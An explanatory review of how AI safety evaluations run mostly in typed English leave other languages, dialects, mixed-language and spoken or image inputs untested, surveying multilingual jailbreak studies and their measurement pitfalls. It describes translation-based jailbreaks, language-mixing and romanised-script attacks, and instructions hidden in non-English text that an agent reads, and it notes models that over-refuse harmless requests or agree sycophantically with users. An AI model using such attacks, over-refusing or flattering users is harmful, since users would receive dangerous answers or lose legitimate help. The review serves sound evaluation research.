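# Languages and input types as unstated limits of AI safety evidence

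## What a safety claim covers when the tests were in English text

AI safety evaluation means testing AI models for harmful behaviour and using the results to judge whether a model is safe enough to use. Most of the tests are requests typed in English. The same models can converse in more than a hundred languages, and people also mix languages in their messages, speak to the models aloud and send them pictures. The *scope of the evidence* for a safety claim is the range of languages, input types and conditions covered by the tests behind it, and a claim that is true within that scope can be false outside it.

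*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, on prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. In English, the model gave no unsafe answers to 75 prompts. Suppose a developer had only that result, released the model worldwide, and wrote in its system card (the developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards at release) that "the model refuses harmful requests". That claim would be broader than the test, because it omits that the test used 75 typed prompts in English and that software graded the answers.

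Gaikwad then ran machine translations of the same prompts in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and counted 35 unsafe answers out of 375. The figure is rough because the samples are small, no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba answers, and some of the gap may come from bad translation or faulty grading. This hardly matters for the wording of the summary, because the English run gave no information about the rate of unsafe answers in Yoruba.

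### The parts of a safety claim

In safety training, a developer teaches a model to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. Training that goes too far produces over-refusal, in which the model also refuses harmless requests. Many products add a guard model, a separate classifier that screens the main model's inputs or outputs. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what these safeguards should prevent.

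Safety training and guard models both depend on examples written in particular languages. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) notes that many base models learn from multilingual text, while most guard models get no specific training on it. A model may therefore understand a request well in a language in which its guard barely works.

Safety tests usually report the unsafe-response rate, which is the share of harmful test prompts that the model helps with. Papers also call it the attack success rate or jailbreak success rate, and some report its complement, the harmless response rate. The grader is often a judge model, a language model that marks another model's answers. The rate is *k*/*n*, where *k* is the number of unsafe answers and *n* is the number of prompts, so it covers only the prompts tested. If those prompts were all in English, a rate of 0/75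 means that the model gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts.

A system that shows no failures in testing may still have a nonzero failure rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the rule of three from medical statistics. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. With no failures in 520 prompts, the rate could be as high as 0.57 percent, or one in 174. By the same rule, Gaikwad's English tests, which also found no failures, are consistent with a rate of up to about 4 percent.

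Dangerous-capability tests, unlike refusal tests, measure what a model could do if somebody got it to try. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which means that with suitable tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under OpenAI's rules, this result calls for stronger safeguards. Failure on these tests is reassuring, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that performance depends heavily on the test examples and the prompt, which makes it difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot do a dangerous task. Testing only in English is probably less of a problem here than for refusals, since developers train these models mostly on English text and the models tend to be strongest in English. For a model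 that also reads photographs and diagrams, a text-only test is a more serious omission.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The definition quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ends with the words "for a given application in a given operating environment." The paper traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described them as an aspiration the company was building towards.

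A safety case has a claim (the model refuses harmful requests from the public) and evidence for it (no unsafe answers to 75 prompts). The argument connects the evidence to the claim and rests on assumptions, here that refusals learned in English carry over to every language the public uses. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published sketch of an AI safety case because it links a claim about cyberattacks directly to evidence, with no argument in between. Their criticism is about form, but if a safety case can leave out the argument, its assumption about language can go unstated too.

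Safety engineers also have a standard way to state the limits of a safety claim, the *operational design domain*, which is the set of conditions in which a system is designed and argued to be safe. The term comes from automated driving, where the conditions include environment, geography, time of day and road features (*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, 2026). Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying the idea to AI in general. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in a storm, and aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design under particular requirements, not "generic" vehicles. Khlaaf argues that general-purpose models have no such boundary, and that nobody can assess their risks without one because the number of possible uses is too large.

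Khlaaf's scheme includes language in a list of protected characteristics, next to age and religion, as an attribute of people whom a system might treat unfairly. That is reasonable, but language is also an operating condition, as rain is for a car, because the safeguards may work less well in some languages than in others.

Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026) report in *Lost in the Tower of Babel* that no major provider lists the languages its models officially support. Asking the models is unreliable. Across 20 phrasings of the same question, Llama 4 Maverick's answers ranged from 1 to 183 supported languages. Mukherjee and colleagues also gave models four kinds of everyday task in 203 languages and told them that they could decline. The models usually attempted the task in more than 94 percent of cases, but the rates of correct work were far lower. The assistant seems just as fluent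 and cooperative to a user who has moved outside the tested conditions.

### Languages and input types

A *low-resource language* has little digital text for training models, however many people speak it. Researchers often classify languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024) counts languages above 1 percent of the archive as high-resource, those between 0.1 and 1 percent as medium-resource, and the rest as low-resource. By its figures, the low-resource group includes over 90 percent of the world's more than 7,000 languages and has 1.2 billion speakers.

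The threshold is a convention, and people disagree about where particular languages fall. Swahili makes up less than 0.1 percent of the archive, so several studies count it as low-resource. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, place it in the middle tier because it is one of Africa's most widely spoken languages and appears in more safety datasets than Hausa does. Two research teams can therefore both truthfully report testing "a low-resource language" and mean quite different levels of difficulty.

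*Code-switching* means mixing two or more languages in one message or conversation, as many bilingual people do without thinking. Testing a model separately in English and in Hindi does not test it on messages that mix the two. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the research, cites earlier work finding that safeguards weaken sharply on mixed input.

How the prompts were produced also matters. The cheapest method is to translate English prompts. A *localised prompt* is a translation that also adapts names, laws and customs to the people who speak the target language. A *natively written prompt* is written in that language from the start. The three can give different results, so "we tested in Bengali" is an incomplete description.

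The *input type*, or modality, is the form in which a request reaches the model: text, image, audio or video. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the vast majority of more than 200 known safety evaluations deal with text-based systems. A spoken request in Tagalog differs from a typed English one in both language and input type, and a developer cannot determine how a model will handle it by simply adding up the results of testing each difference alone.

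### Internal and external validity

A test has *internal validity* when its result is sound for what it sampled, and *external validity* when the result also holds for what it did not sample. Gaikwad's English run may well be internally valid, within the margin of error for 75 prompts, but that does not justify using it to describe the model's behaviour everywhere.

Whether a test's limit is a defect or only restricts how far the result extends depends on the claim. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a cybersecurity test that cuts an AI agent off after a fixed amount of text. If the testers claim to measure the agent's general ability to carry out attacks, the cut-off is a defect in the test. If they claim to measure only what the agent can do within that limit, the test is sound, but the result may not extend to agents with a higher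 limit. Similarly, an English test is a proper test of the claim that a model "refuses harmful requests typed in English", but a biased sample for the claim that it "refuses harmful requests". *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) takes up the principle from Salaudeen and colleagues that validity belongs to the claim a score supports, and that a broader claim needs stronger evidence.

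Kaur describes the step from test to deployment mathematically. Let *Q* be the mix of prompts in the test and *P* the mix that the model meets in use. A clean result on *Q* puts an upper limit on the unsafe-response rate over *Q*, but it limits the rate over *P* only under an added assumption that links the two. For example, if 70 percent of the harmful requests a model receives are in English, and it passes a representative English test of 520 prompts without a failure, the overall rate is at most 0.7 × 0.57 percent plus 0.3 × the rate in other languages. The test included no prompts in those languages, so as far as the evidence shows, the rate there could be 100 percent, which makes the limit on the overall rate a little over 30 percent.

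Nobody expects a rate like that, because people believe safety training carries over between languages. That is a belief about models and needs its own evidence, which more English prompts would not supply. Ten thousand of them would lower 0.57 percent towards 0.03 percent but leave the other term unchanged.

Medicine has made this mistake before, and Gaikwad cites two cases. From 1977 to 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women of childbearing potential out of most early-phase drug trials, a rule it first defended as a protection. During those years, the data on doses, benefits and side effects came mostly from men. According to Gaikwad, when the agency reversed the rule in 1993, it acknowledged that testing on such a uniform group had in effect tuned drugs to middle-aged white men.

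The other case is the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger. Manufacturers calibrated the devices mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Researchers had documented the effect of skin colour in 2005, but no fix had followed. The calibration was sound for the people tested, and testing more people from the same group would only have made it more precise for that group.

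Testing AI models in other languages is easier than bringing women into drug trials, which took new rules and years of work, so developers' failure to do it is harder to excuse. Gaikwad ran the six-language test on a laptop in about two hours. Kanepajs and colleagues put 200 prompts to five leading models in each of the European Union's 24 official languages, and paid the models' providers an estimated $134.54. Such inexpensive checks rely on machine translation and automatic grading. They are enough to find out whether there is something to worry about, but they are much better at finding a gap than at showing that none exists.

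### Declared, undeclared and unknown limits

Every test has limits, and what a reader can do about a limit depends on who knows of it.

A developer *declares* a limit by stating it, for example as "we tested typed English only", where people who rely on the safety claim will see it. A hospital that plans to use the model in Hausa then knows it has to run its own tests, ask for some, or wait.

A limit is *undeclared but known to the developer* when the developer has the information but the summary omits it. The developer may have seen bad results in Bengali and not reported them. More often, it tested only English and the summary names no language. This limit still counts as known, even if nobody knows how the model behaves in Bengali, because the developer knows which languages it tested. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, reviewed nearly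 300 publications and found that academic safety research on English also does a poor job of documenting the language it studied. Most of those researchers presumably didn't think English was worth mentioning.

A limit is *unknown to everyone* when no one has realised that the condition matters. The oximeter's error was unknown in this way until somebody compared readings across skin colours. A model's behaviour on speech that mixes two particular languages over a bad phone line may be a similar unknown today. A developer cannot declare such a limit specifically, but it can say what it tested, so that readers know everything else is untested.

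Failing to declare a test's limits is worse than testing narrowly. A narrow test with declared limits is still good evidence for something, and others can build on it by testing another language or by keeping the model out of places where no one has tested it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recognises a separate type of claim that holds only within defined operating boundaries. If those boundaries are not stated, readers have to guess them, and most will assume the claim covers more than it does. Gaikwad argues that nobody can judge whether a benchmark's undeclared exclusions matter. The risk then falls on speakers of the untested languages, who had no part in the test and are the least likely to learn that it left them out.

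Naming the languages used in a safety test gives attackers very little help, because they can try other languages without reading any documentation. Hospitals and regulators need this information more, since they mostly have only the documentation to go on. There is some reason to withhold detailed results for a language in which a model fails badly, because those results could show attackers where to look.

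Declaring a limit does not by itself correct it. The rule excluding women from early trials was published for all sixteen years it was in force. A declaration can also overstate the testing. Onuoha and colleagues warn that when a developer reports having "evaluated across N languages", readers assume the tests were nearly as rigorous as those in English, but the evidence for one of those languages may be only a few hundred machine-translated prompts checked by one person.

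## Checking whether English results hold in other languages

Testers check whether refusals learned in English carry over to other languages by giving a model the same harmful requests in each language and comparing the rates of unsafe responses. Most comparisons since 2023 have found more unsafe responses outside English. But published estimates of the gap range from a few percentage points to nearly 80, and much of that variation comes from how researchers calculated it.

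### The first measurements

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set. They used Google Translate to translate the requests into 12 languages and the answers back into English. People then labelled each answer as engaging with the request, refusing it, or unclear.

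In English, GPT-4 engaged with fewer than 1 percent of the requests. The paper's best-known figure, 79 percent for low-resource languages, is a "combined" rate, which counts a request as a success if it got through in at least one of Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. GPT-4 did not reach that rate in any single language. The calculation imitates an attacker who keeps switching languages until one works.

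| Group in the paper | Rate in each language | Rate for "any language in the group" |
|---|---|---|
| Low-resource | Zulu 53.1%, Scots Gaelic 43.1%, Hmong 28.8%, Guarani 16.0% | 79.0% |
| Medium-resource | Bengali 13.3%, Thai 10.4%, Hebrew 7.1%, Ukrainian 2.3% | 21.9% |
| High-resource | Hindi 6.5%, Arabic 3.7%, Mandarin 2.7%, Italian 0.6% | 11.0% |
| English | 1.0% | not applicable |

The success rates in the four low-resource languages average 35 percent. If success in one language had been independent of success in the others, the combined rate would have been 84 percent, so the observed 79 percent is roughly what four tries would produce. The combined rate is more relevant to a developer worried about a determined attacker, while the 53 percent rate for Zulu is more relevant to a clinic whose patients write in that language.

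Later papers often mix combined and single-language rates. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* compares the combined rate of 79 percent for low-resource languages with single-language rates "below 15%" for high-resource ones. The gap is large on either measure, with combined rates of 79 percent against 11 and single-language rates of 16 to 53 percent against 0.6 to 6.5.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) paid more attention to translation in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, published in the same month. Native speakers translated 315 harmful prompts into nine languages to create the MultiJail dataset. The researchers tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on these prompts, then used Google Translate to translate the answers into English and GPT-4 to grade them. In an earlier trial on a smaller set, GPT-4's labels had agreed closely with those of human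 graders.

Deng and colleagues ran the test with and without intent to attack. In the version without intent, they entered each prompt with nothing added, as if a person had asked a harmful question in their own language. ChatGPT's unsafe-response rate rose from 0.6 percent in English to an average of 10.2 percent in the other languages, and GPT-4's rose from 1.0 to 6.0 percent. For both models, the rate in the three low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) was roughly three times the rate in the three high-resource languages.

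The version with intent added an English jailbreak text that was circulating publicly. Most of the effect came from this text alone, which raised the success rate in English to 72 percent for ChatGPT and 28 percent for GPT-4. Using other languages raised the averages to 81 and 41 percent, with little difference between high- and low-resource languages. When an attack counted as successful if it worked in any of the nine languages, GPT-4's rate was 79.05 percent. Yong and colleagues reported a nearly identical 79.04 percent, and the two figures are easy to confuse when citing them. The match is a coincidence, because Yong's attack used four languages and no jailbreak text.

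Both papers tested the same version of GPT-4, which allows a rare cross-check. In Bengali, they found similar rates of 13.3 and 12.7 percent, despite using different requests, translators and graders. But their combined rates for "low-resource languages" without a jailbreak text were 79 and 23 percent. The main reason is probably the choice of languages. Bengali counts as low-resource in one paper and medium-resource in the other, and Deng's low-resource group includes no language like Zulu or Scots Gaelic.

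*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a larger test called XSafety, with 2,800 prompts in each of ten widely spoken languages. Most of the prompts came from a Chinese safety test. Professional translators corrected drafts from Google Translate in two rounds. ChatGPT graded most of the answers in English translation, and human annotators judged its grades correct in 88.5 percent of a sample of 1,400.

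All four models tested on XSafety did worse outside English. The share of unsafe responses rose from 1.0 percent in English to an average of 15.9 percent in other languages for ChatGPT, from 10.3 to 18.7 for Google's PaLM-2, from 14.6 to 23.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2, and from 6.0 to 33.4 for Vicuna, an open model. XSafety covers insults, social bias and mental health advice as well as help with crimes. This may be why the same version of ChatGPT scored 8.1 percent in Chinese on XSafety and 2.2 percent on MultiJail.

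### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Developers have long since replaced the models in those three studies, but Gaikwad's six-language test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is more recent. Gaikwad drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench: 50 standard ones, 25 "contextual" ones that come with background material, and 25 asking for copyrighted text. NLLB-200, an open translation model, translated them, and Llama-Guard-3-1B, a small guard model from Meta, labelled the answers. Gaikwad then dropped the copyright requests because they had turned out to measure the model's ability. The model could reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones.

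| Language | Unsafe, standard requests (95% interval) | Unsafe, contextual requests (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0 of 50 (0–7.1%) | 0 of 25 (0–13.3%) |
| Hindi | 2 of 50 (1.1–13.5%) | 5 of 25 (8.9–39.1%) |
| Swahili | 2 of 50 (1.1–13.5%) | 6 of 25 (11.5–43.4%) |
| Bengali | 4 of 50 (3.2–18.8%) | 4 of 25 (6.4–34.7%) |
| Yoruba | 1 of 50 (0.4–10.5%) | 6 of 25 (11.5–43.4%) |
| Tagalog | 2 of 50 (1.1–13.5%) | 3 of 25 (4.2–30.0%) |

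The contextual requests made up only a third of the test but produced two-thirds of the unsafe answers. The intervals are wide, and each overlaps with the English interval in its column, so Gaikwad relies on the pooled total, which is 0 unsafe answers of 75 in English and 35 of 375 in the other languages. If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would occur about once in 770 tests. That figure is approximate because the 375 answers come from 75 requests in five translations each, so they are not independent. A check with a second translator changed the rates by at most 2.4 points, but Gaikwad did not run a similar check on the grader.

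Gaikwad's pooled 9.3 percent is an average over five languages, while the 79 percent from 2023 counts every request that got past the model in at least one of four. The gap between them therefore doesn't support Gaikwad's suggestion that two more years of multilingual safety training explain the drop. Based on the table, a combined rate for Gaikwad's five languages would be between 13 and 47 percent, depending on whether the same requests got past the model in each language. Both studies tested Bengali and Hindi, where the rates were 13.3 and 6.5 percent for GPT-4 in 2023 and 10.7 and 9.3 percent for Llama. The models and requests differ too much for these results to show a trend in either direction.

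*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) is the widest recent test, covering ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. It measures how often a model gave an unsafe answer to the translated version of a request it had answered safely in English. Mean rates of this "bypass" ranged from 21.9 to 44.4 percent. The risk was concentrated in broadly the same language families for every model. Bad translations were concentrated in those families too and may explain some of the shared pattern, but the differences between models remained under every control that Migone applied.

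Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), an earlier account of what appears to be the same study, gives more detail on the method. The prompts came from five existing test sets, including AdvBench, MultiJail and HarmBench. Commercial software translated them, and people reviewed samples of the translations. An automated grader scored more than 210,000 answers, which works out to about 270 prompts for each model in each language. The odds of an unsafe answer were 60 to 90 percent higher in the Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo families of African languages than in low-resource Indo-European languages. Word order, the only grammatical feature tested, made no meaningful difference.

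Welo Data sells multilingual evaluation, so it has a commercial interest in finding a gap, and a press release carried by Web Summit (2026) connects Migone with the company. People with no such interest have found results in the same direction. The first account dates from December 2025, so the models are at least a year old.

### One set of answers, three different gaps

Welo Data reported that unsafe-response rates were up to 25 percentage points higher in other languages than in English, though the increase was less than 6 points for some models. Migone's lowest figure is 21.9 percent. The two sets of figures measure different things, so both can be true of the same answers.

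The table below shows three invented models. Each answered 100 harmful requests in English and the same 100 in another language, here called X.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in both languages | 69 | 38 | 42 |
| Safe in English, unsafe in X | 29 | 12 | 28 |
| Unsafe in English, safe in X | 1 | 7 | 13 |
| Unsafe in both | 1 | 43 | 17 |
| **Raw rate in X** | 30% | **55%** | 45% |
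| **Difference from English** | **+28 points** | +5 points | +15 points |
| **Rate in X, given a safe English answer** | 29.6% | 24.0% | **40.0%** |

The *raw rate* is the share of all requests that got an unsafe answer in X, which for Model B is 43 + 12 = 55 percent. The *difference from English* is the raw rate minus the English rate. Model B's English rate is 43 + 7 = 50 percent, so the difference is 5 points. The *conditioned rate* is the share of requests answered safely in English that got an unsafe answer in X. Model B answered 50 requests safely in English and 12 of those unsafely in X, so its conditioned rate is 24 percent.

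Model B is worst on the raw rate, Model A on the difference and Model C on the conditioned rate. A user writing in X is more likely to get a harmful answer from Model B than from either of the others, even though Model B has the smallest difference and the lowest conditioned rate. Welo Data found real models like Model B, with high unsafe rates across languages and a difference of less than 6 points.

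The right measure depends on the claim. Use of the raw failure rate in language X is appropriate for claims about how safe a model is for speakers of X. The difference from the English rate is appropriate for claims about whether safety training works equally well in both languages. The conditioned rate is narrower. It measures how often the model fails in X on requests it passed in English, which matters for a safety case built on English tests.

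The conditioned rate cannot be negative, and it includes chance variation as well as the effect of language. If a model gives unsafe answers at random one time in five in every language, the difference from English is zero. The conditioned rate is still 20 percent, because a fifth of the prompts answered safely in English get an unsafe answer in the other language by chance. Running the English prompts a second time would show how much of the rate comes from chance.

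Conditioning also means comparing models on different requests. In the example, Model A's rate is based on 98 requests and Model B's on 50, probably the easier ones to refuse. Migone found that nine of ten models changed rank depending on which of three conditioning schemes was used, though all three were meant to estimate the same quantity from the same answers. A buyer should therefore not choose between two models on a bypass ranking alone. A developer can avoid most of the confusion by publishing, for each language, the four counts at the top of the table, so that readers can calculate any of the three measures.

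Much of the apparent disagreement in recent work comes from studies using different measures. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports a raw rate: ten models gave unsafe answers to 18.7 percent of 6,000 prompts in 12 South Asian languages. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports the difference from English, which for GPT-4o Mini in Yoruba was 23 points (from 18 to 41 percent). For Aya 101 the difference was minus 35 points, which the paper attributes to the model's poor understanding of Yoruba. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which tests open models in 59 languages, reports a ratio: for some models, translated requests succeeded 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as English ones. When the English rate is tiny, a small rise can produce a large ratio. For example, an increase from 0.5 to 2 percent is fourfold but only 1.5 points.

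Arithmetic explains only part of the disagreement. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that 22 of 61 model configurations were less safe in English than in low-resource languages. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested six models in ten languages and found high-resource languages safer under plain requests but more vulnerable under deliberate attacks. A study of plain requests and a study of jailbreaks can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same language and both be right.

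### When two rates can be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when it makes sense to compare unsafe-response rates. They treat a measured rate as an estimate of the probability that a request from a stated population, put to the model under stated conditions, gets an answer that meets a stated definition of harm. A comparison is sound if the two probabilities are of the same kind (*conceptual coherence*) and each test measures its own probability accurately (*measurement validity*). Comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another would fail the first condition, however many patients took part.

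Comparisons between tests of AI models often lack conceptual coherence because the tests allow different numbers of tries. If a request succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. If *p* is 1 percent and *K* is 392, that chance is 98 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison of two attack methods in which one had 392 tries per request and the other had one. In their own experiment, they put 160 undisguised requests to Llama 2 up to 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers vary a lot, and 83 percent succeeded at least once.

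The combined rates from 2023 have the same problem. Yong and colleagues compared a 79 percent success rate for translation with 56 percent for a popular English jailbreak text and concluded that translation was at least as effective. But translation had four tries per request, while the jailbreak text had one. A fairer comparison uses Zulu alone, which succeeded 53 percent of the time, about as often as the jailbreak text.

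Measurement validity depends largely on the grader. Let *α* be the true unsafe-response rate. If the grader catches a share TPR of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags a share FPR of the safe ones, the rate it will report on average is

TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*).

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two models that both have a true rate of 50 percent. A grader that is 80 percent accurate on each can still report 60 percent for one and 46 percent for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

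The same formula applies to two languages. Suppose a model's true rate of unsafe answers is 5 percent in both English and Swahili, and the grader catches 90 percent of them in each. If the grader wrongly flags 1 percent of safe answers in English and 6 percent in Swahili, the measured rates will be 5.5 percent for English and 10.2 percent for Swahili, a gap of nearly 5 points that comes entirely from the grader. When most answers are safe, even a small rise in the false alarm rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. An overall accuracy figure, such as the 88.5 percent for XSafety's grader, doesn't rule this out. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the grader's performance separately for each model, and by the same reasoning a multilingual test should report it for each language.

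These objections do not eliminate the gap. In the 2023 GPT-4 test, people did the grading, the grouping was the same for every set of languages, and the difference was far too big for grading errors to explain. The objections matter more for small gaps, such as the 9 points in Gaikwad's test, and for rankings of models with similar scores.

### Testing something other than refusal

Nearly all of this evidence concerns refusals. Chouldechova and colleagues note that most jailbreak studies equate refusal with safety, and that other researchers increasingly question this. A model can score well by refusing too much. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B almost never gave unsafe responses, but in every language it also refused a large share of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

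A safety case may also need to claim that a model does not mislead people, or that it will contradict a user who is dangerously wrong. Refusal rates in 79 languages are weak evidence for either claim. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested a property relevant to the second claim in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's opinion whether or not it is right. A person who believes that a dangerous drug combination is harmless may never make a request that a model would refuse, but an answer that agrees with them could still hurt them.

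Shah and colleagues tested six small to medium-sized open models in 38 languages. They classed 19 of the languages as high-resource, 14 as low-resource, and five, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, as almost absent from the data developers use to train models to follow instructions. The prompts in each language covered 33 topics, from entertainment to illegal activities, with 150 prompts per topic. Translation software produced the text, and two bilingual volunteers per language checked it.

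The models did not write any answers in this test. For each prompt, the researchers supplied one fixed reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or declined, and computed how probable the model found each. The score for a reply of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words) is the average log-probability per token:

*S* = (1/*N*) × Σ log *P*(token | prompt and earlier tokens).

If the agreeing reply scored higher, the prompt counted as a case of sycophancy. The method needs no grader, and it avoids the broken sentences that models often write in languages they handle poorly.

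All six models were more sycophantic in the five least-represented languages than in the high-resource ones. The increase ranged from 11.1 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36.4 for Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages. In the middle group, which includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu, Sarvam-M was slightly less sycophantic than in high-resource languages, and Google's Gemma 3 12B did almost as well. Targeted training seems to have helped only in the languages it covered.

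The gap between high-resource languages and the least-represented ones was no smaller on safety-critical topics. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it was 19.8 points on those topics and 18.2 on neutral ones. In the least-represented languages, several models preferred the agreeing reply on safety-critical topics more than 70 percent of the time.

Shah and colleagues overstate their method when they say it completely separates safety from fluency. A model with poor Lao comprehension must still score one reply above the other, and it may do so because of common phrases or sentence patterns, regardless of what the user believes. That would explain the near-identical gaps on harmless and dangerous topics as well as a failure of safety training would. A preference between two prepared replies is also only indirect evidence of what the model would write to a real user. The result is a good reason to repeat the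 test with freely written answers and native-speaking graders, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often a Lao speaker would get a dangerous "yes".

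## Choosing which languages, dialects and mixtures to test

Safety assessors can't test a model in every language. They should start with the languages that have the most users if their concern is ordinary people getting harmful answers. For deliberate misuse, the number of users hardly matters, because an attacker with translation software can pick whichever language the safeguards work worst in.

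These two aims can produce very different lists. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models with 100 harmful requests in English and in seven African languages, each with more than 10 million speakers. Translators corrected machine translations of the requests, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for five of the models.

| Model | English | Swahili | Hausa | Amharic | Yoruba | Igbo | Xhosa | Chichewa |
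|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 11 | 34 | 8 | **58** | 34 | 33 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 7 | **10** | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | **8** | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 27 | 22 | 14 | **29** |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0 | 8 | 14 | 20 | **30** | 22 | 27 | 14 |

An assessor choosing one African language by number of users would probably pick Swahili and report an unsafe-response rate of 11 percent for Haiku. The rate in Yoruba was 58 percent. GPT-4.1 agreed with human graders less often in Yoruba than in Swahili, but grading errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Haiku refused 83 percent of requests in Swahili and only 20 percent in Yoruba.

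The weakest language is also hard to predict. Yoruba was the weakest for four of the nine models with results on these requests, and Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Xhosa and Chichewa were the weakest for one model each. Some of these rankings depend on one or two answers, but Swahili was never the weakest.

### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

The most detailed industry guidance on the choice is the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). The Forum is an association of leading AI developers, and CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The brief, published in July, suggests three tiers of languages:

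- High-priority languages get full testing. Developers would choose them by number of speakers, presence of likely attackers, available resources, and variety of language families and scripts.
- A second group gets basic testing.
- Low-resource languages get a minimum safety floor and some targeted research.

For jailbreak tests, the Forum recommends covering more languages than this, because attackers can exploit a language that few people normally use with the model. Its general criteria for coverage also include low-resource status, regional threat activity and the likelihood that attackers will exploit weak safeguards.

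The brief does not specify which languages belong in each tier, or the number of prompts or pass mark for the floor. Two developers could both follow it and test very different lists of languages. Because available resources count in a language's favour, the top tier also tends to include languages in which safeguards are probably strongest. The wider jailbreak tests have to make up for that.

The Forum describes five patterns of failure, and a longer list of languages addresses only the first directly:

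- An attacker translates a prohibited request into a low-resource language.
- An attacker mixes languages, dialects or scripts in one prompt, which can defeat filters trained on one language at a time.
- An attacker writes the request in another script or in romanised form, meaning in Latin letters. (Ciphers, which are not part of ordinary writing, raise separate problems.)
- An attacker hides instructions in non-English text inside a document, web page or tool output that an AI agent reads. The user may speak only English, so a list based on users' languages would miss this.
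- A model or grader misjudges what is harmful because local laws, institutions or norms differ.

The brief also gives a reason to test dangerous capabilities outside English. Some technical knowledge exists mainly in other languages, so testing only in English may underestimate what a model can provide. The Forum wants such tests to measure how much the model adds to what a person could already achieve, which requires a comparison with web searches in the same language.

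The choice of languages may depend as much on who can do the work as on the risk. Each test needs native fluency and expertise in a field such as radiochemistry, and few people have both. Export-control rules can restrict who may see the prompts, which may exclude qualified reviewers in other countries. The prompts can also contain dangerous information, and each additional translator, translation service or annotation platform could leak them. A developer that drops a language for one of these reasons has learned nothing about the risk in that language. The Frontier Model Forum asks developers to document such trade-offs.

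### Variation within a language

Testers who have chosen a language still have to decide which form of it to type. Arabic speakers use Modern Standard Arabic mainly in formal settings and regional varieties in daily life. For *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) machine-translated 8,270 harmful prompts from the standard form into Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan Arabic. With each category of harm weighted equally, the Arabic model Karnak's unsafe-response rate rose from 21.5 percent in the standard form to an average of 25.4 percent in the regional varieties. Fanar's rate rose from 11.4 to 12.9 percent, and ALLaM's fell from 7.4 to 6.6 percent, a change within the margin of error.

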